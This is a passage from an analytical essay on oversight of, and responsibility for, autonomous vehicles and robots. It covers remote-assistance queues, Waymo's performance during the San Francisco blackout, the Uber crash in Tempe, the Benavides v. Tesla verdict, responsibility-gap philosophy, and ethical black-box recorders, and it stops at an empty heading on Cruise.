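The first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives. Both cars had a safety monitor but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In the Houston collision (NHTSA report 13781-15395), the operator steered the car onto a grassy slope before it hit the stump, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The collision caused no injuries. Electrek (2026) says the report was the first in which Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver.

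The total was still five in late November. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the same five among 43 reports on the company's taxis. In four of the five narratives, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The fifth gives no reason for the takeover.

These operators started with a stationary or stranded car and had some time to look around, but they still hit fixed objects, so the problem wasn't a slow response to an emergency. The collisions suggest that driving through cameras is difficult even at low speed, although the reports don't establish whether a poor view, the delay or a simple mistake caused them. The speed limit presumably helped keep the damage small.

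Nobody outside Tesla can say how risky its remote driving is, because the company does not disclose how often operators take control. Five collisions would mean that one takeover in ten ended in a crash if operators had taken control 50 times, but only one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September 2026, with three of the five collisions in that period, or about one per 650,000 miles. But this rate is a poor measure of the risk while an operator is driving, because the software drove almost all of those miles.

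Motorhead also reports that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time. Neither company lets its workers drive remotely, so this is to be expected, and the finding does not cover crashes in which bad advice contributed. NHTSA cautions that its crash data do not account for how many vehicles each company runs or how far they travel, so they cannot show which manufacturer is safer. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, adds that individual reports may be incomplete or unverified.

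All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need human help, so the denominator is missing for all of them, not only Tesla. Waymo said that the number of requests would reveal trade secrets and didn't matter for judging its system, because so many requests need no answer. It could have addressed the second objection by publishing the number of requests that agents do answer.

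### How requests form a queue

The number of requests also determines how many workers a company needs. Suppose one worker looks after 40 vehicles, and each vehicle needs help once every two hours on average, for three minutes each time. That is 20 requests an hour, or 60 minutes of work, so the worker is fully occupied.

She will still fall behind because requests arrive at random. Sometimes none come, and sometimes three come at once. She can't answer requests before they arrive, so quiet periods don't help her get ahead, but busy periods leave a backlog that she has no spare time to clear.

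A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on a request. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely around an average of *s*, the wait is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of her time that the requests occupy. With 20 vehicles, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is three minutes. With 32 vehicles, ρ is 0.8 and the wait is 12 minutes, and with 36 it is 27 minutes. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

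Companies can reduce the wait by pooling their workers. If ten workers share 320 vehicles, each is still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait falls from 12 minutes to under 40 seconds because someone is usually free. Waymo, which pools its workers this way, reports about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, 2026).

That ratio is close to the one in the example, but Waymo's agents are probably much less busy. Not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once, and Waymo says a typical interaction lasts seconds. If each of 43 cars needed 15 seconds of help every two hours, the agent would be busy less than a tenth of the time.

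The calculation assumes that vehicles ask for help independently of one another. If the same problem makes all 320 vehicles ask for help at once, the ten workers need 32 rounds of three minutes, and the last vehicles wait 93 minutes. One worker with 32 vehicles would take just as long. Pooling workers therefore shortens waits only when vehicles need help at different times.

### The San Francisco power cut

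On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

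Waymo had introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, as a precaution. For one car at one dark junction, the check takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash. It had also worked in smaller power cuts. But Waymo kept the rule as its fleet grew, and all the cars following the rule relied on the same group of agents.

Requests for help could quickly overwhelm the workers who answer them. In a hypothetical case where 600 cars were driving in the dark area, each asked for help every five minutes, and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would fully occupy 60 workers. Waymo reported about 70 on duty two months later, and they also had to serve its other cities.

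Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. One car could stop several times, but both *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describe the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to fetch the car.

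Stationary Waymo cars also obstructed the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire, according to SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The event therefore overloaded the hotline for getting cars moved as well as the system that sent cars' requests for help to people.

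Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since the cars did what their designers had programmed them to do. In Murphy and Woods's terms, the fault lay in the human–robot work system, which includes the number of agents and the rule for when to suspend the service.

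In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the way companies sort and assign requests can make such delays worse. Some of the stationary cars in San Francisco were blocking other Waymo cars. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to proceed when it can't, because the car in front is still waiting for an agent. Someone has to free the front car first, which requires a view of the whole junction.

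Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they request help less often, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised but would not say how many workers they had added. They maintained that having agents in the Philippines did not affect the outcome, which is plausible, since an extra tenth of a second of delay is negligible compared with the wait in a queue this long.

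### Stopping without human help

The companies' main reply to these worries is that a vehicle should never need a person to be safe. It should be able to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition* by itself, for example by parking on the shoulder. Aurora requires its trucks to do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway, even if no specialist answers. Zoox and Waymo both say their vehicles can pull over with no connection at all.

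If this works, takeover time no longer matters much, because the software handles the immediate danger and the supervisor can take as long as she needs. Markey's office objects that stopping whenever contact is lost shows that the vehicle depends on people. But relying on people to finish a journey is less serious than relying on them to avoid a crash, and a company can reasonably accept only the first.

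The office's other objection is stronger. The reply holds only if the vehicle can get off the road without advice, and in San Francisco many cars waited in junctions or traffic lanes. A car stopped there is unlikely to run anyone over, but it can hold up an ambulance, and the driver behind may not expect it. The passenger may also have good reasons not to want to be there.

Smith would therefore set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under the usual classification of automated driving, published by the engineering society SAE, level 4 systems must be able to reach a safe state without a person. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, where the system depends on a person to take over. On that view, some of Waymo's cars were relying on remote workers that evening in a way the company says they never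 do.

Waymo does have a tool for one such case, when a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can make the car move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. The tool would not have cleared a blocked junction. As of February 2026 it had been used only in training, so an agent's first real use of it will be on a fast road.

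The problem has recurred. KQED reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Walford reports that workers had to tow vehicles out of gridlock in San Francisco after the Fourth of July, and that the head of NHTSA gave driverless-car companies until the end of July to stop obstructing emergency crews.

### Oversight that can work

The evidence gives little support to designs that rely on a person to take over a moving vehicle in an emergency. The car may travel 100 metres before the person in the seat understands the scene, and a remote supervisor also has to deal with the communication delay. The robot needs its own protection during those seconds, such as automatic braking or the envelope protection that Murphy and Woods admired in aircraft. A company that calls the person in the seat a safeguard should have to show that comparable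 people can take over in time.

Remote assistance is easier to defend if the vehicle can wait somewhere safe. The worker has practice and need not hurry, and the software can catch some of her mistakes, though the school-bus case shows that it won't catch all of them. Slow remote driving may be a sensible way to recover a stranded car, and clearing a road could be worth a few scraped fences. Tesla would have to publish the number of takeovers before anyone else could judge whether the benefit justifies the damage.

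People can also supervise the fleet as a whole. During the power cut, the most useful human decision was to suspend the service and send the cars to park, and it would have helped more if it had come earlier. A manager can make that decision without reacting in seconds or understanding any particular junction, as long as she has the authority and knows beforehand what should trigger it. Firefighters at the scene can see when a car is blocking a fire engine, so they should also be able to move it without waiting on hold.

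A company should staff for the worst hour it intends to operate through rather than the average one. It could test its staffing by simulating a blackout, having every affected car request help, and measuring how long the last one waits. If that wait is 90 minutes, the company can hire more people, change the software so that fewer cars request help, or take the cars off the road sooner.

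## Does blame fall on those who had control?

When a supervisor fails to take control in time and someone dies, the EPSRC principles imply that at least one human is responsible, but not which one. It could be the supervisor, the engineers who wrote the software, the manager who decided how many people to put in the car, or the company as a whole. Some philosophers have argued that nobody may be responsible.

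### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines that learn. Applied to the delivery robot that learned its own routes and knocked a pedestrian down, his argument runs roughly like this:

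1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour while in use, so its makers and owners cannot predict everything it will do.
3. The robot learned the dangerous route after it left the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its owner had the necessary knowledge and control.
4. The robot is not a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.
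5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the pedestrian's injury.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept gaps that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that none of the three can fairly be held responsible, so using such a weapon is unethical.

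In both arguments, the step from a lack of prediction to a lack of control is too quick. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but she knows that it may bite someone and can keep it on a lead. In the same way, a manufacturer that lets a robot learn routes among pedestrians can foresee that the robot will sometimes learn a bad one, and can limit its speed. Murphy and Woods similarly said that developers can prepare for failures they can't predict.

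Sparrow anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a commander might take responsibility for a risky weapon, as she does for artillery that sometimes misses, but he thinks holding her responsible becomes unfair as the weapon makes more of its own choices. That worry remains when everyone has taken reasonable precautions and the machine still does something terrible, but it is much weaker when someone has skipped an obvious precaution.

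### Four kinds of gap

The argument so far is about blame, but people can also lack an explanation or a sense of duty. Araiza-Illan and colleagues draw on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps. If a city council ran the delivery robot, they would look something like this:

- **Culpability gap.** The robot injures the pedestrian, but nobody has done anything that deserves blame or punishment.
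- **Moral accountability gap.** The people who built and ran the robot can't explain to her, or to each other, why it took that route.
- **Public accountability gap.** Council officials can't give citizens an adequate explanation of what the robot did on the public's behalf.
- **Active responsibility gap.** Before the accident, the engineers and operators were unaware of their duty to prevent it, or lacked the ability or motivation to carry it out.

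Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the council dismissed a technician, for example, it would have someone to blame but still no explanation of the route. Araiza-Illan and colleagues add that the gaps have technical, social and legal sources, so a technical fix alone will often not be enough.

### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap because responsibility takes several forms, and people who don't meet the conditions for one may still meet those for another. An engineer who never imagined the robot's route may not deserve punishment, but she can still explain why she let it learn among pedestrians. Her company can accept a duty to correct the software and compensate the pedestrian.

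Tigard seems right that there are people to question even without a culprit. But his reply helps the pedestrian only if somebody has the power to make those people answer, and that depends on institutions, not on the concept of responsibility.

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some may be welcome when every option wrongs someone. Suppose a rescue robot can reach only one of two trapped people. A firefighter who had to choose might feel guilty for years, and the public might blame him even though he had no right answer. Letting the robot choose could spare him that. Danaher's argument doesn't extend to ordinary negligence, such as when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian although it could have done so without endangering anyone.

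### Moral crumple zones and meaningful human control

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the reputation of the technology. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose state they did not understand. Elish argues that accounts of such accidents focus on the operators' mistakes and neglect the design that put them in that position.

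Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose a standard that would help to avoid both gaps and crumple zones. They call it *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, and give it two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A delivery robot that slows down when a toddler steps out is tracking its operators' reason not to hurt her.
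- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls, so a car with nobody in it might satisfy both. Having someone in the driver's seat might not be enough to satisfy either.

### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat.

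NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

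| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
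| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

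At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, steering could no longer avoid her, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, to avoid a collision. To prevent violent braking for false alarms, Uber had the car hold off braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The car gave Vasquez no warning when that second began.

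After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was moving at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

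Uber's limit on how fast the braking could increase was part of the problem, as was the one-second delay. A rough calculation from the car's speed suggests that under this limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph if it had begun braking at 1.2 seconds. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

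The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. The two companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked out the braking priorities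 with Volvo, so its system and Volvo's could run together.

### The operator and her employer

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed she had not.

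The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. It isn't, but she would have had more time if she had been watching the road. It is fairer to ask how long Uber could expect one person to keep watching a car that rarely required her to intervene, given decades of research on inattention among people who supervise automation.

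Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague beside her who might notice her using a phone.

Uber's managers knew that operators sometimes used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

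Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The division's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The division used motorised dummies to train operators for people crossing outside crosswalks, but did not design its software to account for them.

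According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the crossing outside a crosswalk by Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so these findings did not determine who should pay damages or go to prison.

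### One prosecution

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another Arizona county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She returned the case to Maricopa County because the conflict ended once Uber was no longer a suspect. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night".

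Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). If she completed probation, a court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019), and no jury considered the company's share of the fault.

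Polk may have had good reasons. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and poor management is not always a crime. The case against Vasquez was also much simpler, because a video and streaming records provided most of the evidence. But without Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law was too narrow. She also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

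Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, and she deserved some of the blame. But she had no control over the disabled brakes, the one-second delay or the decision to leave her alone in the car. All of these contributed to the crash, yet she was the only person convicted of a crime for it.

The car failed the tracking condition. Everyone who deployed it had a reason not to hit pedestrians, but the software did not respond to that reason until Herzberg was in front of the car. It then delayed braking for a second because Uber also wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

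The tracing condition gives a less clear result. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so responsibility for her own neglect traces to her, but responsibility for the car's design does not. Engineers knew that the car would delay braking, managers knew that only one person was watching, and some supervisors knew that operators used phones. The NTSB does not identify anyone who considered these risks together, as a safety manager normally would. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, Uber should have made sure that someone understood the whole arrangement and accepted responsibility for it before the car went onto a public road.

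The crash is also not an example of the gap that Matthias described. People chose the one-second delay, just as they chose to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second operator. The delay did not emerge from a learning process that nobody could predict. Several people could have been asked to answer for Herzberg's death, and the difficulty was in dividing responsibility among them.

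### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami divided the blame in a case about a Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

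In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

More than four-fifths of the total is therefore punitive, intended to punish Tesla and deter similar conduct. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

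Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

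The two sides are in effect disagreeing about tracing. If McGee believed that Autopilot would stop the car, he did not understand the system he was supposed to supervise, and responsibility leads back to the company that sold it to him. Tesla can answer that a driver does not need to understand Autopilot to know that he should look at the road. Both could be true, and the jury's division of fault allows for that. On tracking, the car did not respond to an obvious reason to stop. Much of the dispute is about whether that was a defect or a known limit of a system that left stopping to the driver.

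Others have joined the appeal because of what it could mean for future cases. In a brief listed by U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the Chamber and other business groups ask the court not to make car makers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. The groups are right that juries could otherwise invent a new requirement after every crash, but standards can lag far behind what a company can do. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking in 2018, so Uber did not violate one by disabling the Volvo's system.

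An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or, if it upholds Tesla's liability, to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. Based on the jury's figures, that cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

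### A fine in Sweden

Factories have had dangerous robots for much longer than roads have, and blaming an employer for an accident there is fairly ordinary. CRASAR briefly mentions a Swedish company that was fined after its robot injured a worker. It doesn't explain what the company did wrong, so we can't tell whether the fine was fair or whether the worker also made a mistake.

Workplace safety law generally requires employers to keep machinery safe for the people who work with it. An inspector can therefore ask whether the company fenced off the robot and gave workers a reliable way to cut its power before repairing it. If it didn't, a worker's moment of carelessness doesn't necessarily excuse the company, because the precautions exist partly to protect careless people.

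This approach would suit meaningful human control, since it makes someone responsible for the whole workplace before anything goes wrong. An inspector would check the tracking condition by asking whether the robot stopped when a person came within reach, and the tracing condition by asking which manager, if any, understood the hazard and had the authority to stop the line. Answering either question in the Swedish case would require more facts about the robot.

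### Which cases reach the organisation

Uber had much more control over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee. Uber hired and trained her, chose her route, decided that she would work alone and pointed a camera at her, while Tesla sold McGee a car. Yet a jury found Tesla at fault, and no court judged Uber's part in Herzberg's death. At least in these two cases, the amount of control an organisation had does not explain whether it was blamed.

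The type of legal proceeding explains more about who gets blamed. In a criminal case, a prosecutor chooses whom to charge, and the court can't assign a defendant a percentage of the guilt. In a civil suit, the injured people choose whom to sue, and a jury may be able to divide the fault between a careless driver and a company that made his carelessness more dangerous. Workplace law places responsibility directly on the employer. A statute can also assign liability to a particular party in advance.

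A settlement can keep an organisation's conduct out of court even when a civil suit was possible. Herzberg's family were entitled to settle, and doing so may have served them better than years of litigation. But it meant that nobody had to argue in public about how much the missing second operator mattered.

An operator's failures also tend to be easier to prove than the organisation's. A camera can record an operator looking at a phone, but investigators have to use interviews, policies and personnel records to establish that a company failed to appoint a safety manager. The NTSB could do this in Tempe partly because Uber gave it a comprehensive set of data.

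These explanations fit the three cases, but three cases are not enough to test them. The cases come from two countries and different areas of law, and they attracted attention partly because they were unusual. Tempe was the first recorded death of a pedestrian involving a self-driving car, and the Tesla verdict could still be overturned. The cases also don't show how often operators take the blame alone. To find out, researchers would need to follow every serious injury involving a robot or automated vehicle over several years, and record who made each decision that contributed to it and who was punished or paid compensation. Even that record would be incomplete, because some settlements are confidential.

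## Can outsiders find out what a robot did and get it corrected?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to the tenth of a second because the car had kept detailed records and Uber handed them over. But when a grandmother falls at home beside a care robot, the robot may have kept no useful record, or its manufacturer may refuse to share it with her family.

Public statistics don't help much. For *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues searched an American government list of workplace accidents for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. Another American agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, so the search must have missed more than half of those. The researchers knew that a security robot in a shopping mall had bruised a child's leg only because a newspaper reported it.

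### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, propose that every robot carry an *ethical black box*, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It continuously stores the robot's sensor data, software decisions and motor actions, with the date and time of each entry. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't change how the robot behaves. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that all driverless cars should have to use a single standard recorder.

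Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people. Each recorder holds one entry that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details, which comes close to meeting the EPSRC's fifth rule. A second entry lists how many records there are and how far back they go. The remaining entries describe what the robot did. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture about every ten. It stores a user's commands as they arrive. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

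A typical entry might show that a wheeled robot turned left because it had detected an obstacle on its right. But the draft makes the fields for sensors, motors and decisions all optional, so a robot could comply while recording almost nothing useful.

The default of one entry every two seconds would also be too slow for a car. Uber's software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg repeatedly in 5.6 seconds, and a recorder with the default timing would have captured at most three moments in that period. The entire one-second braking delay could have fallen between two entries. Household robots are slower, and a designer can choose to record more often.

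Another weakness, which matters more to outsiders, is that the checksum at the end of each entry doesn't detect deliberate editing. A checksum is a short code computed from the entry's contents. The draft uses a non-cryptographic one, which catches accidental corruption, but anyone who alters an entry can compute a new code to match. The draft also doesn't specify who may read the box. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) acknowledges that the draft is incomplete and covers only the data and their format.

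Another standard, IEEE 7001-2021, defines levels of transparency for the different groups who need to understand a robot. The draft described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) covers five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The final version has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. For users, the lowest level is roughly a good manual. A middle level lets the user ask the robot why it has just done something, and the highest provides a running explanation adapted to that user.

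A care robot could therefore score well for investigators and badly for the grandmother. The levels are meant to be testable, so a care home could require a certain level in its contract with the manufacturer and check whether the robot meets it.

### Staged accidents

Someone still has to interpret the record. Winfield and colleagues' 2020 paper adopts a method called why-because analysis, in which investigators chart the events and ask whether the outcome would still have happened without each suspected cause.

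They apply it to a fictional accident in which a woman named Rose climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on the floor while her robot fails to call for help. Her alarm bracelet, which she could easily be blamed for forgetting to put on, would have failed too. It sends its signal through the same home hub that the robot relies on, and the robot's log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to that hub. The cleaner had also been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

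A British research project, RoboTIPS, then staged accidents with real robots to find out whether investigators could do this. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and only the victim knew the whole plot. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the robot's log.

The project staged a version of Rose's accident with a humanoid Pepper robot in April 2022 and again that July with new investigators. In its June 2023 scenario, a software virus changed a toy robot dog's behaviour, which distressed a girl who had become attached to it. For ethical reasons, the project did not act out the girl's distress and staged only the investigation. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role in both runs with Pepper and the cause of the toy's misbehaviour.

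The February 2024 exercise had a more mixed result. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps his arms to lift. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but the manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

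The recorder took 12 readings a second and didn't depend on any witness's memory, but a fault that day stopped it from recording data from the sensors on Paul's muscles. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggests that Paul didn't push Mike. Without the muscle readings, the investigators could not be confident of this, and they could not resolve it from the two men's accounts.

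The investigators were confident that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every reading dropped to zero when the box fell. The organisers had in fact disconnected the exoskeleton. The paper calls the zeros unambiguous, but it also recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to the log, because a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. Paul's account helps to rule out a recorder failure here.

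The investigators found the raw numbers hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot or replay them. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they warned that starting with the log is risky, because it looks authoritative even though it contains only part of the story.

These exercises show that people can use such a recorder, but not how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without the log. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton inquiry, was also not entirely an outsider, since he had co-written the 2020 paper. The organisers gave the investigators access to every witness and the whole log, which a company under investigation might not do.

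### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

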